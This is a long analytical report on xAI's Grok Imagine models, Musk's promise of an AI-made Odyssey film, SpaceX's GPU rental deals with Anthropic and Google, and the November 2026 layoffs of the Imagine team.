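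In March, BASENOR had reported a score of 1,329 for version 1.0 on Artificial Analysis. If both scores come from the same list, version 1.5 scored one point higher than 1.0 had, a lead equivalent to winning 50.1 per cent of votes. Version 1.5 may still have been better than that suggests, since new rivals could have pushed the old version's score down in the meantime. Measuring the improvement would require votes between 1.0 and 1.5 over the same weeks, and xAI published none.

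The votes therefore support the narrower claim that Imagine was still among the best at animating a picture in June, against newer competition. They show which clip people liked, but not why. xAI's claims about improved physics, motion and speech, and about generation times, rest on its own word and on examples it chose.

### Photo tools and Image 2.0

While the video model gained references, xAI was turning Imagine's image side into a photo editor. Jin (2026) reported in *Grok Илона Маска получил редактор фото и массу новых инструментов*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that Musk announced a set of templates and tools at the end of July. Photo Edit edited existing photos, Restyle redrew them as comics or in other styles, and Background Remover cut out the subject. Others made profile pictures, emoji and merchandise designs.

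Image 2.0, designed mainly for editing, followed on 7 August and replaced the model behind Quality mode in the apps. Image generators often redraw the whole picture to make a small edit, so changing a person's tie can also change their face. xAI's *Image 2.0* (2026) introduced a "magic wand" that edits the region the user points at and leaves the rest alone. Users could also combine up to five pictures in one request, save a subject on a transparent background, and change a picture's shape, with the model filling in the extra space. xAI said the model planned typography and layout as a designer would and produced sharp small text.

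Some of the templates in that announcement, including Photo Edit, Emoji Creator and Merch Maker, had been in Jin's report a week earlier.

The model ranked second on Arena for both generating and editing images, behind OpenAI's gpt-image-2. The Next Web's *Grok's image tools get a professional upgrade* also reported OpenAI in first place. Arena's rankings come from blind votes by outsiders, so they are better evidence than any claim by xAI about its own typography. The model held second place in image generation for three days, until Microsoft announced on 10 August that its own new model had taken that position (Microsoft AI, *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena*, 2026). The announcement did not cover the editing ranking.

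Developers had to wait only until 11 August for access. OpenRouter's *Grok Imagine Image 2.0* lists the model from that date at 4 to 8 cents a picture, depending on quality and size. Tech Dev Notes recorded an initial limit of five requests a minute, compared with 60 for the Video 1.5 preview in June. Five a minute is enough for a designer but not for an app with thousands of users.

The most detailed outside test came in September from Anvisha Pai, who runs the design company Moda. In *Grok Imagine Pro*, she compared Image 2.0 with the older Quality model, which she calls Pro, on 12 prompts. One prompt asked for a glass with exactly three ice cubes and several objects in set positions. Image 2.0 got it right, while the older model drew six cubes. Both models failed at a simple edit, changing a coffee dripper's shape when asked only to recolour it and add a handle.

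That counts against xAI's claim that the model preserves what users put in, although Pai didn't test the magic wand, because she gave written instructions through another company's service. She made only one attempt per prompt, and her company sells a tool that includes these models. Her timings are harder to dispute. The older model took five to eight seconds per picture, while Image 2.0 typically took a minute. Image 2.0 got the ice cubes right, but the longer wait is a serious drawback for someone who works by trial and error.

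### Limits and moderation

Imagine didn't become easier to access as its models improved. According to Pai, xAI repeatedly gave free users access and took it away during 2026. When they had it, they could make only a few images a day, and xAI changed the limit without notice. Paying subscribers drew on a shared pool of usage.

xAI's policy also charges developers for videos that the system generates and then blocks, as the reseller EmpirioLabs warns its customers. A blocked ten-second clip at 1080p costs $2.50, while a request that fails before any video exists is free. Pai found the same rule for refused images at fal, the service she used. The charge has some logic, because the GPUs have already done the work when the filter checks the clip. But the customer can't see the result and may not know which word or picture caused the refusal.

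xAI could hardly have avoided strict filters after the sexualised images that led to bans and investigations at the start of the year. Its rules forbade sexual depictions of real people, deceptive images of them without disclosure, and election disinformation. xAI charged customers for blocked clips, although it could have absorbed the cost itself.

### No new video model before November

xAI appears to have released no successor to Video 1.5 between August and November. A copy of its developer site from 29 November still offers 1.5 at the summer's prices. Releasebot's *xAI Release Notes* (2026), which collects software updates, has no new Imagine model among its entries from 16 November to 2 December. Nearly all of them concern Grok Build, the company's coding tool, which had ten updates in the second half of November alone.

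## The promise of full-length films

One of Musk's deadlines for Imagine has not passed yet. Since October 2025, he has predicted that it would produce a whole film by the end of 2026. By early December, the company had published seven minutes of film.

### Three versions of the forecast

Musk first made the prediction around the release of Imagine 0.9, writing that Grok would make a film that was "at least watchable" before the end of 2026 and "really good movies in 2027". Ganguly's *Grok will make a watchable movie before the end of next year* dates that release to 5 October, shortly after OpenAI released Sora 2. PC Gamer reported the prediction alongside another forecast from the same period, that xAI's game studio would release a "great" video game before the end of 2026. At the time, a typical Imagine clip lasted about six seconds.

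Musk returned to the subject in June 2026, when Video 1.5 came out. A digital artist who works as Heavy Pulp had used it to make a trailer for an imaginary film of the *Iliad*, and Musk publicly asked him, "Want to make a full movie?", according to *Elon Musk's xAI-generated Iliad trailer takes a swipe at Nolan's Odyssey*. On 17 June xAI posted a second Heavy Pulp trailer, this time for the *Odyssey*. Musk shared it and wrote, "Full movies by the end of this year" (Tomorrow's World Today, 2026). He had dropped the qualifier "at least watchable", but he still didn't specify how long the films would be, how many there would be or who would make them.

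The third version was much more specific. On 22 July, days after Christopher Nolan's film of the *Odyssey* opened, Musk promised that Imagine would make "a full-length movie of The Odyssey" before the end of the year. *Elon Musk Says Grok Will Make an AI 'Odyssey' Film* (Ritman, 2026) quotes him as adding that it would be "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer".

The *Odyssey* is a myth with a cyclops and a witch who turns sailors into pigs, so "historically accurate" is an odd standard for it. Musk had spent months attacking Nolan for casting Lupita Nyong'o, who is Black, as Helen of Troy, and Ritman presumes that he meant the race of the cast. Musk attached a three-minute clip, also by Heavy Pulp, that shows Odysseus in gold armour on a beach, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Aims For 'Historically Accurate' AI-Generated Odyssey Movie*. Digital Camera World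 noticed that Odysseus also appeared to be wearing foam earplugs. In Homer, the sailors stop their ears with beeswax while Odysseus listens to the Sirens.

### The June trailer

The trailer that prompted the June post runs just over two minutes and has 36 shots. Teslarati's *Elon Musk predicts Grok will start to challenge Hollywood* (2026) names the trailer's creator as David Thompson, presumably the person behind Heavy Pulp. The trailer imitates a 1970s Hollywood epic and opens with a concept board describing its style, including the look of 35mm film. It then shows a bloodied helmet on a battlefield, galloping horses, charging chariots and a warrior giving a speech of grief on a rocking ship.

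Teslarati and Tomorrow's World Today were impressed that faces and style stayed the same from shot to shot. That is an achievement for the finished trailer, but it doesn't show how often the model got a shot right, because Thompson published only the shots he kept. He may have generated 40 shots or 700 to get the 36 he used.

Teslarati also credited the AI with the editing, which is doubtful. Video 1.5 made only short clips, each from a starting picture, so someone had to plan the shots, obtain the pictures, choose among the results and put them in order. Grok's Agent Mode, which plans projects, could help with some of that, but neither account mentions Thompson using it.

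### Episode 1

On 23 October the Grok Imagine account on X published a seven-minute video and called it "Episode 1 of our Odyssey series". The account credited a "creative collaboration" with Wonder Studios and the director Dev Walker. Musk shared the video. The full-length film of July had become a series. In *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan's film*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted that the announcement gave no number of episodes. Neither the company nor the studio answered his questions.

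This was a professional production. Its director, Walker, specialises in films made with AI. Filmmaker Justin Hackney and entrepreneur Xavier Collins founded the studio behind it, Wonder Studios, in 2025 and have raised more than $15 million for the company, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

How Walker and the studio divided the work with the model is mostly unknown. Loupia (2026), in *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée*, reports that they edited together footage that Imagine had generated. At 15 seconds a clip, seven minutes needs at least 28 clips, and probably far more, since most shots in a film are shorter. The makers haven't disclosed who wrote the script, whether the narrator is a recorded actor, how many clips they threw away or whether they repaired any with other software. *Grok drops first seven minutes of AI-generated 'Odyssey'* (2026) shows that the October post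 offered "a full breakdown of how it was done" if viewers wanted one. No breakdown seems to have followed.

Musk wrote that Imagine "will make" the film, and the missing details affect how to judge that promise. If people write, direct and edit the film, and Imagine makes the pictures and perhaps the sound, then Imagine makes the film only in the loose sense that a camera does.

Reviewers mostly disliked the episode, though they didn't find it ugly. In a review reprinted in Ammon News' *Grok releases the first seven minutes of its AI-generated 'Odyssey'* (2026), TechCrunch's critic admitted that at moments it looked like real actors on a real sea. But the critic disliked the voiceover, which "seems to go on forever", and the succession of bearded faces shouting stilted lines, and found no momentum and no reason to care about any of the characters. Vargas (2026), in *Grok's AI-generated Odyssey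 series is seven minutes of nothing happening beautifully*, complained of "interchangeable faces" and robotic performances. Some users on X called it a good step for AI video.

Some of the hostility was surely about Musk. TechRadar's *Elon Musk tried to prove Grok could beat Christopher Nolan*, for instance, criticizes the project's "ugly origins" as well as the result. But the reviewers' specific complaints are similar enough to take seriously, and most concern longer stretches of video than the blind votes covered.

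One viewer quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez thought the hard cuts showed where one prompt ended and the next began. Ordinary films also have many hard cuts, but people rarely notice them because the light, the voices and the actors' positions carry over from one shot to the next. Cuts are slightly jarring when these details don't carry over.

### From 36 shots to 1,500

Making a full-length film takes more than extending a good two-minute trailer, as a simple calculation shows. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has published a success rate for Imagine.

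Thompson's trailer has a new shot about every 3.6 seconds. At that pace a 90-minute film, or 5,400 seconds, needs 1,500 shots. Suppose that each shot has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the faces and places as they should be, and that success in one shot has no effect on the next. The chance that *n* shots all succeed at the first attempt is then

0.99^*n*

For 36 shots this is about 70 per cent. For 1,500 it is about one in 3.5 million.

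| | Shots at the trailer's pace | All correct, if each succeeds 99% of the time | All correct, if each succeeds 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer of just over two minutes | 36 | 70% | 96% |
| Seven-minute episode | 117 | 31% | 89% |
| 90-minute film | 1,500 | 0.00003% | 22% |

For the film to have the same 70 per cent chance as the trailer, the model could fail on only about one in 4,200 shots, instead of one in 100. A model that seems almost ready when it makes a trailer can therefore still be far from making a film unaided.

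If every shot lasted the full 15 seconds, the film would need only 360 shots. With a 99 per cent success rate for each shot, the chance of getting them all right would be nearly 3 per cent. But a face or a room has more time to change in a longer clip, so the success rate would probably fall.

The assumption that shots fail independently is also crude, because failures tend to cluster. A crowd of soldiers with shields may go wrong repeatedly, while a view of the sea rarely does. If the reference image of the hero has the wrong scar, every shot of him will repeat the error. This clustering changes the exact odds, but a film still has far more opportunities for error than a trailer.

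### Are retakes the answer?

Filmmakers can retake a failed shot. If a shot succeeds with probability *p*, it takes 1/*p* attempts on average to get a good one. At 99 per cent, 1,500 good shots need about 1,515 attempts, so about 15 retakes would make the film possible, provided someone notices which shots are wrong.

The film would be affordable even with a far worse success rate. If only one attempt in ten were usable, which is closer to how people work with these tools, the film would need 15,000 attempts. A six-second clip at 720p costs 85 cents through the API, including the starting picture, so the total would be $12,750. One person could watch all the clips in 25 hours.

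Better tools also raise the success rate. Without references, each shot has to match all the others. A 36-shot trailer has 630 pairs of shots, and a 1,500-shot film has more than 1.1 million. Small differences between neighbouring shots can add up until the man in the last scene no longer looks quite like the man in the first. The image references that xAI added at the end of July let a filmmaker compare every shot with the same few pictures, so a 1,500-shot film needs only 1,500 comparisons. Thompson's trailer came out too early to use them, but Walker's team could have done so in October.

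So consistency looks like a problem that money and patience can solve, but solving it wouldn't necessarily make a film watchable. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk says Grok is making a 'historically accurate' AI Odyssey movie* (2026) noted that a feature also needs a coherent screenplay, believable dialogue, voices, music and editing. Nearly all the faults that reviewers found in Episode 1 are of this kind. A character who looks exactly the same in every shot can still have a face like all the other bearded men on the ship, and a line that matches the actor's lips perfectly can still be bad.

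These weaknesses are less noticeable in a trailer than in an episode. A trailer can cut from a helmet to a chariot to a ship, and nobody expects to see the same room twice or follow a conversation. In a film, two people may talk at a table for four minutes, and the audience has to believe that each is listening to the other. Generating that scene 50 times gives the director more to choose from, but it helps only if the script is already good and one of the 50 versions has a good performance.

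People can still make an AI film by writing the script, recording the voices and cutting the scenes themselves, and using the model for the pictures. That seems to be roughly what happened in October. A studio could make a 90-minute film the same way, but it would take much longer than Musk's posts implied.

### The deadline

In early December, Musk's promise looked likely to run late, but its deadline of 31 December 2026 had not yet passed. No second episode or film appears to have come out since October, and in November SpaceX laid off most of the team that worked on Imagine.

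Episode 1, which runs seven minutes, appeared 93 days after Musk promised the film. A 90-minute film would take 13 episodes of that length. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, counts anything over 40 minutes as a feature, which would take six. The company would have to release at least five more in the last 26 days of the year, unless it publishes the rest as one film. Walker and Wonder Studios may have finished more than they have shown, and as outsiders they could continue without the laid-off team while Imagine stays available. But the film of the *Odyssey* that Musk described in July is very unlikely to arrive on time.

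His October 2025 forecast is easier to meet because he named no story or studio. A film by any Imagine user might count if enough people watched it to the end.

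## SpaceX's turn to renting out computing power

In March 2026, when Musk defended Imagine's gross margin, xAI divided its chips among its own projects. In May, SpaceX began renting GPUs to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and it later agreed to rent more to Google. Both companies compete with Grok. By the autumn, each GPU used for video was one that SpaceX could have rented to a competitor for several dollars an hour.

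### The Anthropic agreements

Anthropic announced the first deal on 6 May. The deal gave Anthropic all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, while SpaceX moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* quotes the prospectus's description of this as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity". If the chips would otherwise have been idle, running Imagine on them had cost little more than the electricity.

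SpaceX didn't plan to give up its own models. In a prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company said it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 and offering outsiders "select compute capacity". In late May Musk said the short lease had been SpaceX's idea, because "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

Over the following months, SpaceX rented out more computing power. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 GPUs in both data centres, a total of nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). By 26 October, when Anthropic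 filed for its own share sale, the companies had amended the terms. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once it had all the capacity, which it expected in December.

"Up to" matters because either company can end the two agreements early. Neither can cancel one agreement before January 2027 or the other before March 2027, but after that each requires only 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the earliest exits in early April and at the end of May 2027. Even if Anthropic paid the full fee on both agreements from December until the end of May, it would pay $18.6 billion, about 15 per cent of the headline total.

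### The Google agreement

SpaceX disclosed the second deal on 5 June. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for roughly 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put the total at about $30.4 billion over 33 months, but argued that the contract required a smaller amount. *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that Google could terminate the deal if SpaceX didn't deliver access to the chips by 30 September.

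Particle News reports that SpaceX had a month's grace after the deadline before Google could choose to accept fewer GPUs and pay proportionally less. It also reports that after 31 December either party can leave on 90 days' notice, and that Google described the arrangement as a short-term bridge while demand for its Gemini Enterprise service exceeded its own capacity.

*Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 23 November that Google was paying a lower amount, roughly $800 million a month. SpaceX may have delivered fewer chips than it had promised. At the contract price, $800 million would pay for about 96,000 GPUs, some 14,000 short of the order. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, and the Times may simply have had a different figure. If the explanation is right, SpaceX could have delivered each GPU it kept for its own products that autumn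 to Google for about $8,400 a month.

The table lists the terms. The last row is the monthly fee divided by the number of GPUs and by 730, the average number of hours in a month.

| | Anthropic, June terms | Anthropic, October terms | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | About 325,000 | – | About 110,000 |
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| Total if it runs its full term | $43.75–46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | About $30.4 billion |
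| When either side may first give notice | After three months | January and March 2027 | After 31 December 2026 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $5.27 | – | $11.46 |

Google's price per chip is more than twice what Anthropic's was in June. The chips may differ, since Colossus 1 contains both older and newer models, and Google was buying in a hurry. Anthropic's October fee would pay for about 806,000 GPUs at its June price, or 371,000 at Google's.

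### What the rent did to the cost of a clip

Both prices are well above the $3.33 per GPU-hour used in the earlier illustration of Imagine's gross margin, where a ten-second clip took 240 GPU-seconds, cost 22 cents to make and sold for 70 cents. At Google's price, renting out those 240 GPU-seconds would bring in 76 cents.

So a clip could have a gross margin of 68 per cent and still earn less than renting the same chip to Google would have. Economists call the 76 cents the opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. Gross margin doesn't include it, so Musk's claim in March could have been true and still not have protected Imagine in June.

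The opportunity cost is real only if someone would rent the chip. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's lawyers told the SEC on 1 June that if the Anthropic agreements ended, SpaceX could easily move the capacity to other customers because frontier AI computing was scarce, or use it for its own models. The lawyers had a reason to make this sound easy, because they were arguing that SpaceX didn't depend on Anthropic enough to have to file the contracts. But Google signed a deal four days later. According to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*, SpaceX also held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft, and Musk had embraced the rental business after initial reluctance.

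### How much of SpaceX's revenue is rent?

Renting out computing power quickly raised SpaceX's AI revenue. The AI segment took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, almost the same as the $813 million of the third quarter of 2025. Its revenue rose to $2.56 billion in the second quarter, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that $1.6 billion of that came from cloud agreements signed during the quarter. In the third quarter the segment, by then renamed Super Intelligence, took in $7.56 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that the segment had overtaken Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

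Several articles in November went further. Faisal wrote that renting computing power to Anthropic and Google brought in over half of SpaceX's revenue, and Udinmwen (2026) made the same claim in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. The claim was probably wrong for the most recent quarter with available figures.

The AI segment made up 52 per cent of SpaceX's $14.575 billion revenue in that quarter, but besides computing rentals the segment includes Grok, X and Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought. Cape Fear Advisors found a better measure of rental revenue in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report to the SEC. One unnamed buyer, "Customer B", supplied 34.5 per cent of the company's revenue, or about $5.03 billion. Bloomberg later reported that Customer B was Anthropic.

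The other rentals can't have added enough to bring the total to half of SpaceX's revenue. In the second quarter, the segment brought in about $0.96 billion outside the cloud agreements. If those other businesses brought in at least as much in the third quarter, rentals came to no more than $6.6 billion, or 45 per cent of SpaceX's revenue. Google didn't start paying its full fee until October.

The claim may soon come true. At $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic and $800 million a month from Google, rentals would bring in $11.7 billion a quarter. If all other revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, rentals would make up at least 55 per cent of the total.

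SpaceX is also spending heavily on the data centres. EconoTimes put the segment's capital expenditure in the third quarter at $16.44 billion, more than twice its revenue. SpaceX needs to start earning money from that many chips soon, which helps to explain what Musk began telling his engineers.

### "Revenue per GPU"

In August Musk told the AI staff that revenue per GPU, not benchmark scores, would decide whether the company was competitive. The Times based its account on three people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal. Musk also warned that companies that could not cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting out their computing power.

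SpaceX was already renting out its computing power. Musk reportedly renamed the engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). Engineers had to justify their GPU use every week, and Udinmwen reports that Musk called "wasting GPUs" a firing offence.

Revenue per GPU is a sensible basis for dividing chips between products. SpaceX has already paid for the chips, and electricity costs about the same whether they are making videos or answering questions for Anthropic's customers, so the company can compare the two uses fairly well by the revenue each brings in. Imagine's high rankings had never shown whether anyone was paying for its clips.

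Training a new model earns nothing until the model is on sale. Suppose a new video model needed 10,000 GPUs for two months. At Google's price, SpaceX would give up about $167 million in rent. A six-second clip from Video 1.5 sells for 85 cents through the API, so SpaceX would need to sell nearly 200 million clips to bring in that much, not counting the chips needed to generate them. A company that judged only by this quarter's revenue per GPU would never start training, but after a year or so without training, it would have nothing to sell except the use of its chips.

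Ehsan (2026) noted in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* that, by Musk's own standard, SpaceX's smartest move may be to help its rivals win, and that the short exit clause could make this strategy fail. In response to the SEC, SpaceX said other customers would take the chips. That is convincing if one customer leaves for its own reasons, but much less so if the general shortage ends, because Anthropic and Google would then have the same reason to leave at about the same time, and other buyers would also need the chips less.

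Both customers also have other capacity on the way. Google called its contract a bridge. Cape Fear Advisors lists Anthropic's firm longer-term commitments with other suppliers at $5.2 billion in the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028. Anthropic may still keep renting from SpaceX, since its demand may grow even faster, but these plans make today's rent an uncertain guide to what a GPU will be worth in 2028, and therefore to whether SpaceX should keep a video team.

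### Coding, companions and the main Grok model

SpaceX kept some chips and engineers for its own products, and it made its largest bet by far on coding. In April it obtained the right to either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for a collaboration (INDmoney's *How SpaceX’s AI Problem Became A $26B Google and Anthropic Deal* (2026)). Under the deal, Cursor would use xAI's data centres. During the second quarter SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, outright, and SiliconANGLE reported that SpaceX expected to complete the purchase in the third. Gerut names the acquisition among the reasons for that quarter's jump in AI revenue.

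The price of Cursor equals more than five years of Google's rent at the contract rate. Revenue per GPU leaves out this cost, so Cursor's sales raise the measure as soon as SpaceX owns the company, regardless of the price.

There is still a sensible argument for preferring coding to video. Businesses pay for programming tools because they save the time of expensive employees, and those payments can rise with use, unlike the flat fee Imagine's subscribers pay. OpenAI had made the same choice when it closed Sora. SpaceX's executives had called coding a priority in February, before the rentals began, so the preference predated Anthropic's payments.

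SpaceX gave smaller projects lower priority. In September, it ended its AI companions, the animated characters that users could talk to in Grok. Tesla engineers moved to work on the main Grok model, which powers the chatbot.

Imagine's share of computing power had also shrunk before the November layoffs. The evidence is press reporting, including Udinmwen's description of Musk sidelining Imagine, and SpaceX hasn't published how it divides its chips between products. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer GPUs. SiliconANGLE reported that SpaceX's computing capacity had grown from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in a year, so the share of a product that kept the same number of chips would have fallen by more than two thirds. But because so much of the new capacity went to customers, Imagine may well have lost GPUs too.

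### Could Imagine have paid the rent?

By Musk's measure, Imagine deserved its GPUs if it earned more from each one than Google would pay to rent it. The following comparison is an illustration, because two of the necessary numbers aren't public.

Video 1.5 Fast takes about 25 seconds to make a six-second clip at 720p, so a system making one clip at a time would finish about 144 an hour. At the API price of 85 cents per clip, including the starting picture, selling all of them would bring in $122.40. Google pays $11.46 per GPU-hour in rent, so Imagine would bring in more than renting out the same GPUs only if each clip used ten or fewer. At Anthropic's June price, the limit would be 23 GPUs.

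The result depends heavily on the inputs. With version 1.0's price of $4.20 a minute and the Times's figure of $800 million from Google for all 110,000 GPUs, an hour of clips would bring in about $60, enough to rent only six GPUs.

More generally, Imagine's revenue per GPU-hour is

*R* = 3,600 × *p* × *s* / (*t* × *g*)

where *p* is the price of a clip, *t* is the number of seconds it takes to make, *g* is the number of GPUs it occupies and *s* is the share of the chips' time that goes into clips someone pays for at that price. The price and the time are known, at least roughly. The other two are the missing numbers.

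| GPUs per clip | All time paid for | Half paid for | A tenth paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $122.40 | $61.20 | $12.24 |
| 8 | $15.30 | $7.65 | $1.53 |
| 16 | $7.65 | $3.83 | $0.77 |

If a clip needs only one GPU, Imagine earns more than the $11.46 Google pays, even if the chips bring in no revenue 90% of the time. If a clip needs eight, SpaceX has to sell about three quarters of the chips' time at full price to beat Google's rate. That would be hard for a consumer product, because many clips go to subscribers who have already paid their fee, and people make fewer videos at 4 a.m. than in the evening. Google pays for its GPUs whether or not it uses them.

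The table leaves out the engineers, storage, payment fees and content filters that a video service needs, which makes Imagine look better than it should. It also understates Imagine's value in some ways, because the 25 seconds is how long the user waits, which may include time in a queue, and one GPU may be able to work on several clips at once. The table also treats subscribers' clips as worth nothing, although some people presumably pay for SuperGrok because it includes Imagine.

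xAI counted 41.5 million videos a day in January. If each had taken 25 seconds on a single GPU, they would have kept about 12,000 GPUs busy day and night. With eight GPUs per clip, they would have needed 96,000, nearly as many as Google ordered. At Google's price, 12,000 GPUs would rent for about $100 million a month and 96,000 for about $800 million. The load in the autumn may have been quite different, with a newer model and tighter limits on free use. In January, xAI could present a billion videos a month as a sign of success, but by the autumn any videos that nobody paid for were using GPUs it might have rented out.

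## The November 2026 layoffs

SpaceX laid off about 60 people who worked on Imagine in the week before 13 November 2026, two or three weeks after it published the first episode of the *Odyssey*. Mike Nicolls, president of its AI unit, told staff in a memo that the change would "better align our structure and resources with critical business priorities". Nicolls didn't name the priorities in that sentence. Reports differ on whether anyone on the team stayed.

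### Sixty, seventy or everyone

The number 60 comes from The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*, which cites people familiar with the situation. It reported that the SpaceX Super Intelligence group had laid off around 60 people "in the past week" and that they made up most of the Imagine team. In the Chinese press, 钛媒体's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品* appeared on the evening of 13 November, Beijing time, and 界面's *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* (2026) followed half an hour later. Both add that a few employees stayed to keep the product running. They read like summaries of the same report, so they don't confirm it independently.

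钛媒体 wrote on a Friday that the layoffs happened "last week", which would mean 2 to 8 November. The Information's wording suggests they happened on or after about 6 November, and its report is the better guide because it is the original.

Around the same time, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that the whole multimodal team of about 70 people had gone. Multimodal AI works with pictures, sound or video as well as text.

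The New York Times published its account on 23 November. According to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), the Times reported that Nicolls had announced that month that he was disbanding the 60-person Imagine team. The Times quoted his memo, which is good evidence of what the company told its staff. The summary doesn't give the day of the announcement, so the memo may have come before or after the first layoffs.

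| | The Information | QbitAI | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | About 13 November | About the same time | 23 November |
| Number | Around 60 laid off | About 70 gone | 60 in the team |
| Group | Imagine team | Multimodal team | Imagine team |
| Extent | Most of the team | All of it | Team disbanded |

The descriptions "most of the team" and "disbanded" can both be true. Nicolls could abolish the team as a unit with its own manager, plan and allocation of chips, lay off most of its members, and move the rest to another group to fix faults and keep the service running.

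Rounding could also explain the different numbers. If 60 people lost their jobs and five stayed, the team had 65 members, which one reporter might round down to 60 and another up to 70. QbitAI's claim that everyone was laid off is harder to reconcile with a few people staying, unless those few came from elsewhere in the company. QbitAI may also have counted a different group, since a multimodal team could include people who trained Grok to interpret images and never worked on Imagine. Still, all three accounts are consistent with SpaceX ending development of Imagine and dismissing nearly everyone who worked on it.

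### A team without its founders

Imagine began losing its builders before SpaceX bought xAI. In late January 2026, Patel, a former Nvidia engineer who played a key role in developing the video generator, announced he was leaving after nine months. Storyboard18's *Ex-Nvidia engineer exits Elon Musk’s xAI nine months after building Grok Imagine* (2026) reports that the team had roughly three months to build a competitive video model from scratch, and that Musk personally reviewed its work. Patel must have joined around April 2025, so the three-month schedule fits the launch that August.

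At a staff meeting in February, Musk made Imagine one of xAI's four main areas, with Guodong Zhang in charge. "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader," Musk said, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). Zhang announced his departure 29 days later. Bloomberg's report on that week's departures also named Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang. It isn't clear who led Imagine after that.

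Other senior people left at about the same time. Manuel Kroiss, who had led coding since February, announced his resignation, and on 29 March Business Insider reported that Ross Nordeen had left too. Nordeen was the last to leave of the 11 people who had founded xAI with Musk, according to Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years*. Three of the four leaders Musk had named in February were co-founders, so three of the four main teams lost their leaders within seven weeks. On 30 March, Musk was still calling video the main future of AI.

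By May, more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on the Grok models had left since the purchase, not counting the co-founders. The Information reported that some had resigned, that the company had fired or laid off others, and that Meta and Thinking Machines, another AI company, had hired some of them. The figure covers all of Grok, so it doesn't show how many worked on Imagine. In November, SpaceX laid off more people from one team in a week than had left the Grok models in those roughly three months.

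字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), a June profile of xAI's Chinese engineers, describes Zhang and another co-founder, Zihang Dai, as early leaders of the work on Imagine and Grok's coding model. It also names seven engineers who had stayed. SpaceX went public that month, which brought those with shares closer to being able to sell them and removed one reason to stay for anyone who had been waiting for the listing.

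The team could evidently work without its first leader, since all of the summer's new models came out after Zhang left. But by November no founder remained to argue for video when executives divided up chips and staff, which may have made the team easier to cut.

### Coding tools and Grok Bot

SpaceX most likely cut the team to concentrate on coding tools and on Grok Bot, its AI agent, which carries out tasks for users instead of only answering questions. 界面 attributes this priority to people familiar with the matter.

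钛媒体's Chinese summary describes the company as shifting resources towards coding and Grok Bot, while 界面's describes it as only giving them priority. A shift might mean that Imagine's chips or budget went to those projects, whereas priority could mean only that they came first when new chips arrived. The difference is probably one of translation, so neither summary establishes where the chips went.

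On the August day when SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, Musk joined a video meeting with Cursor's employees. He told them that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. In *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, Pearl (2026) points out that this account rests on five anonymous insiders, and describes the purpose of the purchase as catching up with OpenAI and especially Anthropic.

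At a staff meeting in November, Nicolls also stressed several times that SpaceX trailed Anthropic in AI, according to IT之家. Anthropic built its business on text and code, so a better video generator would have done little to help SpaceX catch up.

SpaceX had already closed the AI companions in September, and that autumn it also moved resources away from Digital Optimus, a joint project with Tesla to train Grok as an AI office worker. IT之家 reports that the early work included having the AI play the video games *Diablo* and *League of Legends*. It also reports that the team fell short of Musk's expectations and that the Tesla engineers then moved to Grok's core model and its coding abilities. Digital Optimus had much the same aim as Macrohard, another of the four main areas in February. If they were the same effort under two names, SpaceX had cut back two of the four by mid-November.

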